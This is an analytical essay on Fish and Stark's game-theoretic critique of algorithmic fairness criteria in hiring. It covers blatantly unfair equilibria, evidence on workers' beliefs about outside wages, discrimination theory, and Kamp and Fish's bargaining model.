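Proposition 3.2 covers a market in which everyone knows the outside wages and $o(f)\le o(x)$. In one equilibrium, the firm offers any wage up to $o(f)$, and the candidate accepts only offers of at least $o(x)$. The candidate can't do better, and neither can the firm. Hiring this candidate would cost at least $o(x)$, which is no less than the cost of a replacement, $o(f)$, so the firm loses nothing by making an offer that the candidate will turn down. Since all the beliefs are correct, this is a Nash equilibrium as well as a self-confirming one.

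With the true outside wages from the example, 1 for the firm and 1.5 for the candidate, the firm can again offer 0.5, but this time the candidate refuses and takes the better job.

| | False beliefs | Correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's offer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate's response | Accepts | Refuses |
| Candidate's payoff | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Firm's payoff | 1.5 | 1 |

The decision rule and the market are the same in both columns, but the candidate loses in one and gains in the other. Fish and Stark infer that no fairness criterion based only on the decision rule can distinguish the two cases. They also think it would be a mistake to blame only the firm, because the unfairness depends on the whole market, including what people believe about it.

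The inference about criteria is sound, though the missing information is quite ordinary. An auditor who also had a record of acceptances would immediately see the difference. The case with correct beliefs is also slightly artificial, because the firm has no particular reason to offer 0.5 when any other offer the candidate refuses would give it the same payoff. The point about blame is more doubtful. It is persuasive if the firm is as ignorant as the candidate, but much less so if the firm knows what the candidate could earn.

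### Blatant unfairness and three test cases

Fish and Stark define a condition that they think is bad enough to count as unfair on any reasonable view, without trying to define fairness itself. An equilibrium in a two-party game is blatantly unfair to one party if that party's payoff is zero or less and the game has another equilibrium in which both parties have positive payoffs. The low-wage equilibrium in the example meets this definition because the candidate gets −0.5, and different beliefs could sustain a wage of 1.5, which would give each side 0.5. The definition doesn't require the firm to prefer the alternative, and here the firm would lose 1 by moving to it.

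In this definition, zero is the moral line between results that a party can accept and results that it can't. Fish and Stark assume that both parties agree on where that line is. If we measured the candidate's payoff by salary alone, it would never be negative, and only unpaid work could be blatantly unfair.

The definition doesn't mention merit or protected attributes, so candidates don't have to prove that they deserve better or that they belong to a recognised group. Fish and Stark connect the definition to Anderson's idea that equals justify their actions by principles acceptable to each other. A firm that leaves the candidate below zero, when both could have ended up above zero, has acted in a way that the candidate could not accept.

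If the false beliefs led to a wage of 1.01 instead of 0.5, the candidate still wouldn't know that they could earn 1.5 elsewhere, and the firm would take 0.99 of a surplus of 1. But because the candidate's payoff would be 0.01, the equilibrium would no longer be blatantly unfair, as it would be at a wage of 1. Fish and Stark could reasonably answer that every threshold has cases just above it and that they set out to identify only the worst ones. Even so, the firm regards and treats the candidate the same way at a wage of 1.01 as at 0.99.

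Suppose that the candidate's prospects really are poor. The market would pay them 0.5, the firm could hire a replacement for 0.5, and everyone knows both facts. The firm offers 0.5, and the candidate accepts and gets a payoff of −0.5. This outcome is blatantly unfair by the definition, because there is another self-confirming equilibrium in which the firm wrongly believes that the candidate could get 1.5 elsewhere and that a replacement would cost at least as much. In that equilibrium the firm pays 1.5, the candidate accepts, and the firm never discovers its mistake.

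Fish and Stark admit that it is odd for correct beliefs to be the unfair ones. They don't recommend that firms deceive themselves, and suggest that changing the market may be the remedy. This case may be common outside the model. As they point out, if every firm believes a candidate has no alternatives, no firm makes a good offer and the belief comes true.

The verdict on this case depends on which equilibria we count. If we counted only Nash equilibria, the same outcome would not be blatantly unfair, even though the candidate would be just as poor. A firm that knows it can find a replacement for 0.5 can guarantee itself at least 1.5 by offering this candidate nothing, so the candidate never ends up above −0.5 in a Nash equilibrium. Fish and Stark acknowledge that the choice of equilibrium strongly affects the normative conclusions.

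If self-confirming equilibria count, any wage can be an equilibrium wage. A wage of 1.5, which leaves both sides above zero, is therefore always available as the alternative, so the second half of the definition is satisfied in this game whatever the true state of the market. An outcome is then blatantly unfair to the candidate exactly when the candidate's payoff is zero or less, which makes the definition a minimum-income test.

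The definition gives a different result when jobs are scarce. For games with many candidates, Fish and Stark count a payoff of zero or less as blatantly unfair only if another equilibrium would give that candidate a positive payoff and leave every other player either above zero or no worse off than before. If the only employer in a market has 60 jobs for 100 applicants and offers each applicant either 1.5 or nothing, 40 applicants end up with a payoff of −1. Giving one of them a job would mean taking it from someone else, whose payoff would fall from 0.5 to −1, so none of the 40 suffers blatant unfairness.

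This would be true even if all sixty jobs went to men and the forty people without work were all women. This hiring would clearly violate statistical parity. Fish and Stark accept that criteria that compare groups fit most naturally where a monopolist has too few jobs, but they see such a monopoly mainly as a reason to change the situation through policy. But a sole employer has more power over its applicants than any other firm in their examples, and a relational egalitarian would want to object to that power even if there were enough jobs.

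### Subordination or low pay

Fish and Stark describe the candidate in scenario A as lacking social standing. They argue that the low payoff comes from the relationship, because each side acts on beliefs about the other, and that the candidate cannot renegotiate it. This lasting disadvantage fits Anderson's account of hierarchy as a durable inequality better than a single bad offer would.

The definition, however, refers only to payoffs. It misses a standard example of a subordinate, the well-paid servant of a kind master, because the servant's payoff is positive. A firm that pays 2.5 in equilibrium has a payoff of −0.5 and so suffers blatant unfairness under the definition, although few people would say that its new employee dominates it. Fish and Stark notice this symmetry between firms and candidates, but concentrate on candidates because firms are less clearly moral agents.

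Scheffler's test for an equal relationship is whether each party lets the other's interests constrain its decisions. The firm fails this test in both scenarios, which differs from the earlier results. In scenario B it pays well only because it thinks it has to, so the candidate gets a better wage than in the other scenario, but the firm's attitude is the same.

Fish and Stark concede part of this. They say their approach is largely consistent with requiring a minimum level of welfare and differs mainly in its motivation. They expect the two approaches to diverge in games where the parties disagree about each other's payoffs or are unsure of their own goals, but they leave those games to future work. They also note that readers can accept the example without being relational egalitarians, as long as they find the candidate's situation unfair in some way. The game supports the claim that the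 situation is unfair, which is weaker than the claim that the candidate is subordinated. To show that the firm is the candidate's superior, we would need information about its power or attitude that isn't in the payoffs.

### Would search expose the error?

An economist might object that people in scenario A would soon find out the truth, because a single refusal would reveal what the market pays. Fish and Stark answer that the candidate always accepts and so never explores. This is right for their game, which the parties play only once, so the candidate could not use the information later. But real applicants expect to work for years and could use it.

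Suppose the candidate thinks there is a one-in-three chance that other employers pay 1.5 and a two-in-three chance that they pay nothing. The expected wage elsewhere is 0.5, so refusing an offer of 0.5 loses them nothing on average. Someone with a long career ahead should refuse at least once, because they could keep earning the higher wage if they found it. False beliefs are more likely to keep wages low for a candidate who is certain that other employers pay little, who can't risk a month without pay, or who is even more pessimistic than the firm, as Proposition 3.1 allows.

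The applicants' beliefs may also be too implausible to take seriously. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that self-confirming equilibrium places no prior restrictions on beliefs, so it leaves out what people can predict from knowing one another's payoffs. They cite a stricter version by Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine that is meant to capture such predictions. An applicant who knew that a firm profits at any wage below 2 might suspect that its rivals do too, and wonder why none of them would pay more than 0.5. The hiring game excludes this reasoning because the market in it has no payoffs. Surveys would be needed to find out how long real workers remain mistaken.

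### What workers believe about other employers

The most direct evidence comes from Germany, where Jäger, Roth and colleagues added questions to a representative household survey in 2019 for *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*. They asked employees how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. For the 558 respondents whose answers could be linked to administrative records, the researchers compared the answers with what had happened to the pay of former co-workers who left the same firm and were unemployed before starting elsewhere.

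Workers in firms where those who left gained 10% more expected to gain only about 1% more if they left themselves. With accurate beliefs, they would have expected 10% more. The estimated slope was 0.107 (standard error 0.040) after correcting for noise in the co-worker averages. A second benchmark predicted each respondent's outside wage from a much larger set of job changes and gave a slope of 0.091. Workers seem to anchor on their current wage and assume that other employers pay about the same. When asked how their pay ranked within their occupation, 51% placed themselves between the 40th and 60th percentiles, although only 20% belonged there.

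Anchoring hurts the people who have most to gain from moving. When employers are ranked by how much they pay comparable workers, employees of firms at the 24th percentile underestimated their outside wage by about ten percentage points. Fairly recent hires and workers at firms with high turnover made similar errors, which is some evidence against the view that job search corrects them. The errors also varied little with education, age or sex, so comparing men with women might not reveal a problem.

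Jäger and colleagues then tested whether information changes people's plans. In a 2022 online experiment with 2,468 full-time employees, they showed about half the participants the average wage of people with the same occupation, sex, age group, region and education. Those who had underestimated this wage by ten percentage points raised their estimate of what they could earn at another employer by about five points. A ten-point rise in that estimate increased the stated probability of quitting by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 23%, and the stated probability of asking for a raise by 4 points. People reported these intentions minutes after seeing the figures, so the results don't show that anyone changed jobs or earned more.

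The same researchers built a model that explains why search may not correct the error. Some workers can learn about the market for free, while others must pay a cost $c$. Leaving aside any general optimism or pessimism, a worker in the second group who earns $w_j$ estimates the best available wage as a weighted average of $w_j$ and the true best wage $w_{\max}$, with weight $\gamma$ on their own. They search only if

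$$(1-\gamma)(w_{\max}-w_j)>c$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a job that pays €500 more a month seems to pay only €50 more, so a worker who would search only for a gain of at least €100 stays in their current job. Firms anticipate this, and some form a low-wage sector that employs people who underestimate what other jobs pay. But these firms lose informed workers, which limits how far they can push wages down. Fish and Stark's game has no such limit. Their mechanism seems real, but an error of ten percentage points is far smaller than the error in the worked example, where the candidate thinks the outside wage is a third of its true level.

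In a larger study, *Why Workers Stay*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) dispute how much beliefs matter. They surveyed nearly 10,000 full-time German workers and asked about pay at specific firms instead of an unnamed next employer. Only 20% thought they would earn the same at each of three large companies picked at random from a list of 30. The pay differences that workers expected between firms had a correlation of 0.42 with the firms' measured pay premiums, the extra that a firm pays comparable workers. According to the *Online Appendix for “Why Workers Stay”*, 18% had known exactly what their current job would pay when they applied, and another 27% had had a rough idea.

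Many of these workers would not move even for more money. When Caldwell and colleagues offered them a hypothetical 20% raise at a firm they had named as a possible destination, 39% preferred to stay. The researchers estimate that switching costs a typical worker the equivalent of 7% to 18% of annual pay. When asked why people are reluctant to switch, respondents mentioned a general dislike of change, their firm's non-wage benefits and their social connections more often than pay. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that preferences, more than beliefs, keep workers where they are. They also suggest that question order and anchoring within the survey could have influenced earlier results.

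The two sets of findings are less contradictory than they look, because someone can know that one famous company pays more than another and still misjudge the job they would get if they had to leave their own. But the second study weakens the link between wrong beliefs and low pay, since a worker who would refuse a 20% raise may stay in a badly paid job even with accurate beliefs. Neither study closely matches the hiring game, because both surveyed people who already had jobs, and attachment to a current employer can't explain why an unemployed applicant takes a bad offer. Jäger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the lowest wage unemployed people would accept was close to their previous wage. This suggests that a low wage in one job may carry over into the next.

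*Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility* (Heß and Miano, 2026) extends the question to changes of occupation, using a survey of 4,506 full-time workers in Germany linked to their employment records. On average, the workers underestimated wages in occupations similar to their own and overestimated how much retraining they would need. When asked to name the two occupations closest to theirs, only 30% named at least one that experts placed among the ten most similar. Workers in lower-paying firms again made larger errors.

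Heß and Miano also gave randomly chosen respondents accurate information. Seeing wage figures for other occupations raised their willingness to look for work there by 15% of a standard deviation. The information still affected beliefs and intentions nine months later, which makes it less likely that people were merely reacting to the survey. The lasting effects also suggest that workers had not been learning this information on their own, even though it was relevant to their plans.

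Much less is known about firms' beliefs. Bertheau and Hoeck (2025), in *Firms' Beliefs About Wage Setting*, asked a representative sample of Danish firms whether they paid more or less than their competitors and checked the answers against official wage data. About 18% were wrong, and small firms were wrong more often. It is easier for a firm to know how its wages rank than what a particular applicant could earn elsewhere, and Denmark may differ from Germany. But if most employers have a fair idea of the market and many low-paid workers don't, the realistic version of the example is the one in which only the firm knows that the candidate could earn 1.5, and it offers 0.5 anyway.

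## Why decision rules that meet every criterion can still be part of that outcome

Suppose the firm in the hiring game makes its low offer of 0.5 to every applicant, and they all accept it under the same false beliefs. The equilibrium is then blatantly unfair to each of them, but Fish and Stark prove that such a firm can satisfy the usual fairness criteria. Their Proposition 3.4 applies beyond hiring to any game of complete information between a firm and a candidate, as long as the game has a blatantly unfair equilibrium. The firm plays the game separately with each candidate and uses one decision rule for all its moves. For each criterion, Fish and Stark construct a rule that satisfies it but still puts at least one candidate in the blatantly unfair equilibrium.

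### One offer for everyone

The firm can meet most of the criteria by making everybody the same offer it makes in the unfair equilibrium. When the decision is a wage, statistical parity requires that, for every wage $z$, the share of people who get at least $z$ be the same in every group. If everyone gets 0.5, that share is 100% in every group for wages up to 0.5 and zero for higher wages. Equalised odds requires the same shares across groups among people with the same true label, and these are again 100% and zero.

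Individual and counterfactual fairness hold for the same reasons as when a firm refuses everybody, and the proof for individual fairness works for any measure of similarity. For counterfactual fairness, Fish and Stark make the restrictive assumption that the protected attribute has no effects in the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Sex, for example, can't influence anyone's schooling, work history or job offer. Every rule is then counterfactually fair, because changing the attribute can't change any decision. Fish and Stark need this assumption to ensure that the low offer itself doesn't depend on the attribute.

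Suppose instead that a firm offers women 0.5 because it thinks other employers discriminate against them, and would have offered a man 1.5. If only women apply, everyone gets the same offer, but the rule isn't counterfactually fair. Fish and Stark suggest that racial discrimination may often take the form of beliefs about outside options, but their proof doesn't cover cases where race shapes those beliefs.

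### A different offer for each label

Sufficiency needs a different construction, because a single offer for everyone violates it when the groups' base rates differ. Fish and Stark therefore give each label its own offer. For example, the firm could offer 0.5 to qualified applicants and 0.4 to everyone else. In both groups, everyone with the higher offer would then be qualified and nobody with the lower offer would be. This requires at least as many possible offers as labels. The firm also can't choose its offer at random in the unfair equilibrium, because people with different labels could then receive the same one.

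Real firms can't identify qualified applicants this reliably, but a firm that makes mistakes can also satisfy sufficiency. It could reuse the selection that satisfied sufficiency in the earlier two-group example, offering 0.5 to the 100 people it selected and 0.4 to the other 100. All 200 would still have a negative payoff if they accepted.

Proposition 3.4 gives a suitable rule for each criterion, but no single rule that satisfies them all. No rule can satisfy both statistical parity and sufficiency when base rates differ. Statistical parity requires each offer to be equally common in both groups, and sufficiency requires its recipients to be equally likely to be qualified in both. Together, these imply that the two groups contain the same share of qualified people.

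Corollary 3.5 avoids this conflict by giving every candidate the same label. Fish and Stark justify the shared label by noting that each candidate in the hiring game creates the same surplus with the firm. In their example, the firm offers everyone a wage of 0, which leaves each candidate who accepts with a payoff of −1, although a wage of 1.5 could also have been an equilibrium. This rule satisfies statistical parity, equalised odds, sufficiency and individual fairness together. It is also counterfactually fair if the firm would have offered 0 whatever the candidate's protected attribute.

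### Where the proposition stops

The proof also covers group criteria beyond the three well-known ones, but some of the rules it produces are bizarre. Accuracy equality, for example, requires a rule to be right equally often in every group. If the firm refuses a qualified candidate in the unfair equilibrium, it can satisfy this criterion by refusing every qualified candidate and making offers to every unqualified one, because it is then wrong about everyone in every group.

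No sensible firm would adopt this rule, but the proposition doesn't require one to. Fish and Stark call a rule blatantly unfair if it is part of a blatantly unfair equilibrium with at least one candidate, even if the firm could do better by changing its other decisions. This allowance hardly matters in the hiring game, since any wage can be an equilibrium wage under suitable beliefs.

The proposition doesn't carry over to games with many players. In the two-player version, the firm can choose a bad offer for one candidate and then treat the others however the criterion requires. It loses this freedom when candidates compete. Suppose a firm has one job and two applicants from different groups, and knows one of them would work for less. If it always hires the cheaper applicant, no equilibrium satisfies statistical parity, so no equilibrium can both satisfy it and be blatantly unfair.

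Fish and Stark acknowledge that a game with many players may have no equilibrium that satisfies a given group criterion. But their example still holds if the firm has a job for everyone, because each candidate's decision is then independent of the others'. Making the same low offer to all of them can still be a blatantly unfair equilibrium.

### Neither dislike nor prediction

Economists usually explain discrimination in one of two ways. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes dealing with members of some group and will pay to avoid them. The Open University's *Becker's 'employer taste' model* notes that the theory assumes this prejudice without explaining it and treats it like any other preference. In statistical discrimination, an employer can't observe individuals' productivity, so they use group membership as evidence of it because the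 groups differ on average.

Taste-based discrimination costs the employer money. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation quotes Becker as saying in 1993 that an employer loses whenever he turns down a black worker for an equally productive white worker who costs more. But the firm in the hiring game makes an extra 1 by paying 0.5 instead of 1.5, and it needn't dislike anyone to do so.

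Fish and Stark give a test for each type of discrimination. There is no taste-based discrimination if the causal graph has no direct arrow from the protected attribute to the decision, and no statistical discrimination if candidates from every group create the same average surplus with the firm. A firm that offers everyone the same low wage passes both tests, because its offer doesn't depend on race or sex and every candidate creates a surplus of 1.

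Some economists recognise a further type of discrimination that is closer to the hiring game. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) examines employers who treat groups differently because of false beliefs about them. In the experiment, participants acting as employers saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. They offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the two groups had performed equally well.

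The employers thought that the Americans had done much worse, and they adjusted their offers when the researchers told them the true averages. A researcher who assumed that the employers' beliefs were accurate would have blamed prejudice instead. *Race Discrimination* (Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer, 2020) also discusses recent work on "invalid" statistical discrimination.

Fish and Stark's mechanism is still different, because the false beliefs in their game are about what candidates could earn elsewhere, not how productive they are. Suppose a firm offers women 0.5 and men 1.5 because it wrongly thinks that women have worse alternatives. If the causal graph includes this belief as a step between sex and the offer, the firm passes both of Fish and Stark's tests. This supports their view that the two standard explanations are incomplete. But the firm's offers violate statistical parity, so the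 example doesn't show that fairness criteria would miss the problem.

### The argument step by step

The case against the fairness criteria has four premises:

1. A low offer can be part of a blatantly unfair equilibrium.
2. A firm can make this offer under a decision rule that satisfies all five criteria.
3. If a rule can satisfy a criterion and still be part of an outcome, the criterion cannot prevent that outcome.
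4. A blatantly unfair equilibrium is an unequal social relation.

It follows that the five criteria cannot prevent unequal relations.

The low-wage example supports premise 1, if we count equilibria in which people hold false beliefs. Premise 2 is true when candidates are equally qualified and the protected attribute doesn't influence the offer. When base rates differ, no rule satisfies all five criteria, but a critic can still show that each criterion on its own allows a bad outcome.

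Fish and Stark call Proposition 3.4 "not a particularly difficult result", but a single example is enough to show that a rule can meet a fairness criterion and still be blatantly unfair. A profit-seeking firm would happily make everyone the same low offer, so this rule is not contrived like the one that is wrong about everybody.

Dwork and colleagues treat fair classification as an optimisation problem, in which the firm picks the rule with the lowest expected loss $L$ among those that satisfy individual fairness:

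$$\min_M\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim M(x)}\,L(x,w)\quad\text{subject to individual fairness}$$

Here $w$ is the wage offered to applicant $x$. If every applicant would accept 0.5 but nothing less, and replacements cost more than that, the firm's most profitable rule is to offer everyone 0.5. This rule already satisfies the constraint, so imposing individual fairness changes nothing. Dwork and colleagues deliberately leave firms this freedom, because they want to prevent arbitrary distinctions while otherwise letting firms pursue their own interests.

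The easy proof limits how new Proposition 3.4 is, since Dwork and colleagues had already pointed out that a constant rule always satisfies their criterion. Fish and Stark reply that their wider point is new. Earlier critics had shown that constraining a decision rule may not keep the whole system fair over time, whereas Fish and Stark argue that fairness isn't a property of the rule. They support this by comparing the two equilibria that have the same low offer but different beliefs, which doesn't depend on Proposition 3.4.

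### When the criteria forbid the low offer

The third premise is the weakest, because "prevent" can mean stopping every bad outcome or only stopping many of them. A criterion that some bad outcomes satisfy can't stop them all, but it may still stop many, just as seat belts prevent deaths even though some people who wear them die in crashes.

Fish and Stark's Proposition 3.4 shows that blatant unfairness can occur even when an existing fairness criterion is met, but not how often it does. A firm that pays everyone 1.5 satisfies the same criteria and isn't blatantly unfair to anyone. Fish and Stark therefore mislead when they call the absence of blatant unfairness "incompatible" with the existing criteria and compare their result to those of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues. Those earlier theorems show that certain criteria cannot hold together except in special cases.

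The criteria also forbid some blatantly unfair outcomes. Suppose a firm offers 0.5 to one candidate and 1.5 to another who is identical in every respect relevant to the job. The distance between the two candidates is zero, so the firm violates individual fairness, which requires the same lottery over offers for both. If each candidate stands for a group, the firm also violates statistical parity, because everyone in one group and nobody in the other gets at least 1. It violates equalised odds too, since both candidates have the same label. Only sufficiency is certain to hold, because everyone has the same label and so an offer is equally good evidence of it in both groups.

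Making the firm treat the two candidates alike may or may not help the one who gets 0.5. Suppose the firm knows that this candidate would accept 0.5 and that the other would refuse anything below 1.5, and it believes that a replacement would cost $c$. Offering both of them 1.5 gives the firm a total payoff of 1. If it offers both of them 0.5 instead, it keeps the first candidate, has to replace the second, and expects

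$$1.5+(2-c)=3.5-c$$

If $c$ is 3, offering 0.5 would give the firm only 0.5, so it pays both candidates 1.5 and the blatant unfairness disappears. If $c$ is 2, the same offer gives the firm 1.5, so the first candidate stays at 0.5 and the second no longer gets an offer worth accepting. The criterion prevents the bad outcome only when the firm thinks replacements are expensive enough.

Fish and Stark could reply that their two scenarios needn't involve the same firm, since they allow the better-treated candidate to be hypothetical, to live at another time or place, or to apply to a different firm. Suppose one firm pays all its applicants 0.5 and another pays all its applicants 1.5. Each firm satisfies individual fairness and statistical parity, even if most women apply to the first and most men to the second. An auditor who checked each firm separately would find nothing wrong. This is a good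 objection to auditing firms one at a time, but the auditor could detect the gap by applying statistical parity to the two firms together.

### Is the low offer discriminatory?

Fish and Stark call their blatantly unfair equilibria discriminatory. But if the firm makes every candidate the same offer, the only inequality in the game is between the firm and the candidates. A follow-up paper, *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024), distinguishes this kind of inequality from inequality between groups of candidates.

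The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition: a person suffers discrimination when something disadvantages them because of a trait they have. This doesn't always require someone else to fare better. In one of the entry's examples, an employer with only female staff fires one of them because she is a woman. She is worse off than she would have been as a man, even though no male employee was treated better.

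A firm that offers everyone 0.5 doesn't discriminate in this way either, because it would have made the same offer to a candidate of another race or sex. Fish and Stark could say that the relevant trait is having prospects that employers see as poor, since the firm would have offered more to a candidate whose prospects looked better. Some philosophers allow any trait to count, however trivial. But then almost every hard bargain would be discrimination, and the word would no longer describe anything distinctive about how people treat women or racial minorities.

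It is better to say that the firm wrongs its candidates without discriminating against them. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about American states that educated white children but not black children. If the states owed every child an education, they wronged black children both by treating them worse than white children and by denying them the education they were owed. The second wrong would have remained even if the states had educated no children at all.

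In *The Injustice of Discrimination*, Knight thinks the best account of why discrimination is unjust may combine comparative and absolute disadvantage. But he defines discrimination as differential treatment, so on his account too, the absolute harm of a low wage wouldn't by itself make the firm's offer discriminatory. This objection only affects whether we call the low offer discrimination, since the offer could still be an unequal relation between firm and candidate.

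### A problem with comparison

Premise 4 treats blatant unfairness as a kind of unequal relation, but Fish and Stark define blatant unfairness by payoffs. A purely distributive rule could therefore exclude it by requiring that everyone's payoff be above zero whenever possible. Fish and Stark concede this, and add that a rule maximizing the smaller share of the surplus would split it equally. In the hiring game, the firm would then have to pay 1.5.

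The argument therefore counts against criteria that only compare people, not against every principle for distributing goods. Distributive philosophers have long made a similar complaint about strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters. Their levelling-down objection is that a strict egalitarian would rather have everyone equally badly off than some people better off than others. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that fairness research has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, and that enforcing group fairness does avoidable harm to everyone involved. Neither objection relies on relational equality.

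Fish and Stark's motivation differs from that of welfare-based approaches. They say those approaches usually rest on equality of opportunity and so face Anderson's criticisms, because they neglect the social equality of workers and give officials paternalistic power over them. Fish and Stark raise the same worry about existing fairness criteria, since someone has to decide which data to use as labels, which attributes to protect and who can avoid the algorithm altogether.

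This reply counters some defences of a minimum but not the minimum itself, which Anderson supports for her own reasons. Fish and Stark's definition also allows paternalism outside their model, because the firm and the candidate may disagree about which payoff counts as zero, and someone would have to judge how much a candidate needs.

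## Unequal pay among workers with equal merit and equal bargaining positions

In Fish and Stark's low-wage equilibrium, the candidate accepts 0.5 only because they don't know what other employers would pay. An employer could answer that the problem calls for better information and has little to do with equality. But in Kamp and Fish's hiring market, everyone knows what leaving a negotiation is worth, all candidates are equally good at the job, and nobody starts with a bargaining advantage. One group of candidates can still end up with far more pay than another, and firms can still take nearly everything.

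### Offers, delay and leaving

The market pairs firms with candidates at random. Each pair can create a surplus of 1, which the two divide by making alternating offers. A coin toss decides who proposes first. If the other party accepts, both leave the market. If the other party refuses, either may walk away and look for a new match. If both stay, the one who refused makes the next proposal.

After each round of delay, the surplus retains only a fraction of its value, called the discount factor $\delta$. When $\delta$ is 0.9, a share of 0.5 one round later is worth 0.45 now. Kamp and Fish describe a second parameter, $\tau$, as the cost of leaving, but in their proofs a party who leaves gets $\tau$ times the average share it could expect from a new match. With a $\tau$ of 0.3, that party gets 30% of the average, so a higher $\tau$ makes leaving easier. Both parameters are the same for everyone.

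Kamp and Fish look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which every threat would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. This standard is stricter than self-confirming equilibrium, where mistaken beliefs about untried actions can persist. In Ariel Rubinstein's original version of the game, neither side can leave, and the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. With a $\delta$ of 0.9, whoever proposes first gets about 0.53. Kamp and Fish adapt a later result by Ponsati and Sákovics, who showed that the game can have many equilibria when both sides can walk away.

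Suppose there are two groups of candidates, and a firm's match comes from group 1 with probability $p$. Write $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the average share that the firm keeps when it hires from each group, so that the candidates get $1-f_1$ and $1-f_2$. Theorem 1 states that if $\tau\le\delta^2/(1+\delta)$, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium for every pair of shares between 0 and 1 that satisfies three conditions:

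$$f_1,f_2\ \le\ \frac12\cdot\frac{1+\delta-2\tau}{1-\tau}$$

$$f_1\ \ge\ \frac12\cdot\frac{1-\delta+2\tau(1-p)f_2}{1-\tau p}$$

$$f_2\ \ge\ \frac12\cdot\frac{1-\delta+2\tau p f_1}{1-\tau(1-p)}$$

The first condition limits the share the firm can take from either group. The other two set a minimum for the firm's share from each group. That minimum rises with the firm's share from the other group, because a firm that does well with one group has less to lose by walking away from the other.

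For example, if $\delta$ is 0.9, $\tau$ is 0.3 and the groups are equally large, the theorem applies because $\tau$ is below its limit of about 0.43. The firm can keep at most 0.93 of the surplus when it hires from group 2. If it keeps that much, members of group 1 can push the firm's share down to 0.22 when it hires them. Members of group 1 then get about 0.78 and members of group 2 about 0.07, so group 1 is paid nearly eleven times as much for the same work.

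The largest possible gap between the groups is $(\delta-\tau)/(1-\tau p)$, which here is 0.71. It grows as the badly paid group gets smaller. If only one candidate in ten belonged to group 2, the gap could reach 0.82, because almost everyone else the firm might hire would demand a high share, so group 1 could bargain for more.

### Why nobody breaks the pattern

The averages of 0.78 and 0.07 come from the shares that candidates get when each side proposes first:

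| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's share if the firm proposes first | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Candidate's share if the candidate proposes first | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| What leaving is worth to the candidate | 0.23 | 0.02 |

If the firm offered a member of group 1 only 0.7, the candidate would refuse and demand 0.81 in the next round. The firm would agree, because the remaining 0.19 would be worth 0.17 after the delay, exactly what the firm could get by leaving. The candidate's 0.81 would be worth 0.73 after the delay, so it makes sense for the candidate to refuse anything less than 0.73 now.

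A member of group 2 has no such threat. If they refuse the firm's offer of 0.02, the firm walks away at once and they get the same 0.02 from the rest of the market. The firm loses nothing by leaving, because if it stayed, the candidate's next proposal would leave it no better off. If a member of group 2 proposes first and asks for more than 0.12, the firm refuses and offers 0.02 in the next round.

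Members of group 2 correctly believe that leaving is worth only 0.02 to them. It is worth so little because every other firm would treat them the same way, and each firm does so because it knows that leaving is worth so little to them. Unlike in Fish and Stark's example, a refusal would reveal nothing new. Neither better information nor a change in how one firm treats them would alter what other firms pay.

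### Equal treatment of the two groups

Most of the fairness criteria would detect this gap, because firms pay the two groups differently for the same merit. Suppose, then, that we discard every equilibrium in which the groups get different average shares. If $f_1=f_2=f$, the three conditions reduce to

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{1-\tau}\ \le\ f\ \le\ \frac12\cdot\frac{1+\delta-2\tau}{1-\tau}$$

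With the same numbers as before, the firm's share can be anything from about 0.07 to 0.93. Equal pay for the two groups therefore rules out a gap between them but hardly restricts the gap between the firm and the candidates. Kamp and Fish point out the upper end of this range, where the firm's share exceeds the candidates' by $(\delta-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0.86. The rest of the filter is calculated from their conditions and is not in their paper.

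The filter identifies which existing equilibria are compatible with equal treatment, but it doesn't predict the effects of a law requiring equal treatment, because such a law would change the game. A firm that had to give both groups the same share might no longer be able to threaten one group with a worse offer. Some equilibria that pass the filter could then stop being equilibria, and new ones could appear. But if a firm could choose among the equilibria that pass, it would choose the worst one for candidates. It gets 0.58 on average when one group receives 0.78 and the other 0.07, but 0.93 when both receive 0.07.

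Kamp and Fish accept that fairness metrics could detect the gap between groups, but object that the metrics would lead people to correct it by equalising shares. They argue that this correction may not last, because the inequality arose even though the candidates were equally entitled to the surplus from the start.

This is right about a one-off payment. If the state compensated group 2 for its low pay this year, everyone could return to the same strategies next year. It is less convincing against a rule that stays in force long enough to change what people expect. Because there are many equilibria, good arrangements can persist as well as bad ones. An equal split between firm and candidates, with both groups getting 0.5, is also a subgame perfect equilibrium, so if everyone came to expect it, no one would gain by departing from it even after the rule ended.

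### Learning to accept little

Theorem 1 describes arrangements that would persist but not how anyone would reach them. Kamp and Fish therefore study a simpler game in which a firm and a candidate each use a learning algorithm. The game lasts a fixed number of rounds, neither can leave, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In each round, one party makes an offer and the other simultaneously sets an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer it would take.

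The algorithm is called follow the regularised leader. After each play of the game, it calculates what every possible strategy would have earned against all of the opponent's past moves, and it plays the one with the highest total next time. Regularisation means subtracting a penalty from strategies that differ from a chosen reference strategy $\alpha$. In the version that Kamp and Fish use for their convergence results, this amounts to

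$$s^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{s}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{t}u\big(s,\text{opponent's move at } k\big)-\frac{2}{M}\cdot\mathbf 1\{s\ne\alpha\}\right]$$

Offers and thresholds are multiples of $1/D$. Kamp and Fish require $M$ to be greater than $2D$, which makes the penalty so small that it can only break ties. Any remaining ties go to the largest offer or threshold.

Theorem 4 covers the single-round game, where one party makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. If no starting value is 0 or 1, the two algorithms settle on the smallest of the proposer's first offer, the responder's first threshold and the responder's reference threshold.

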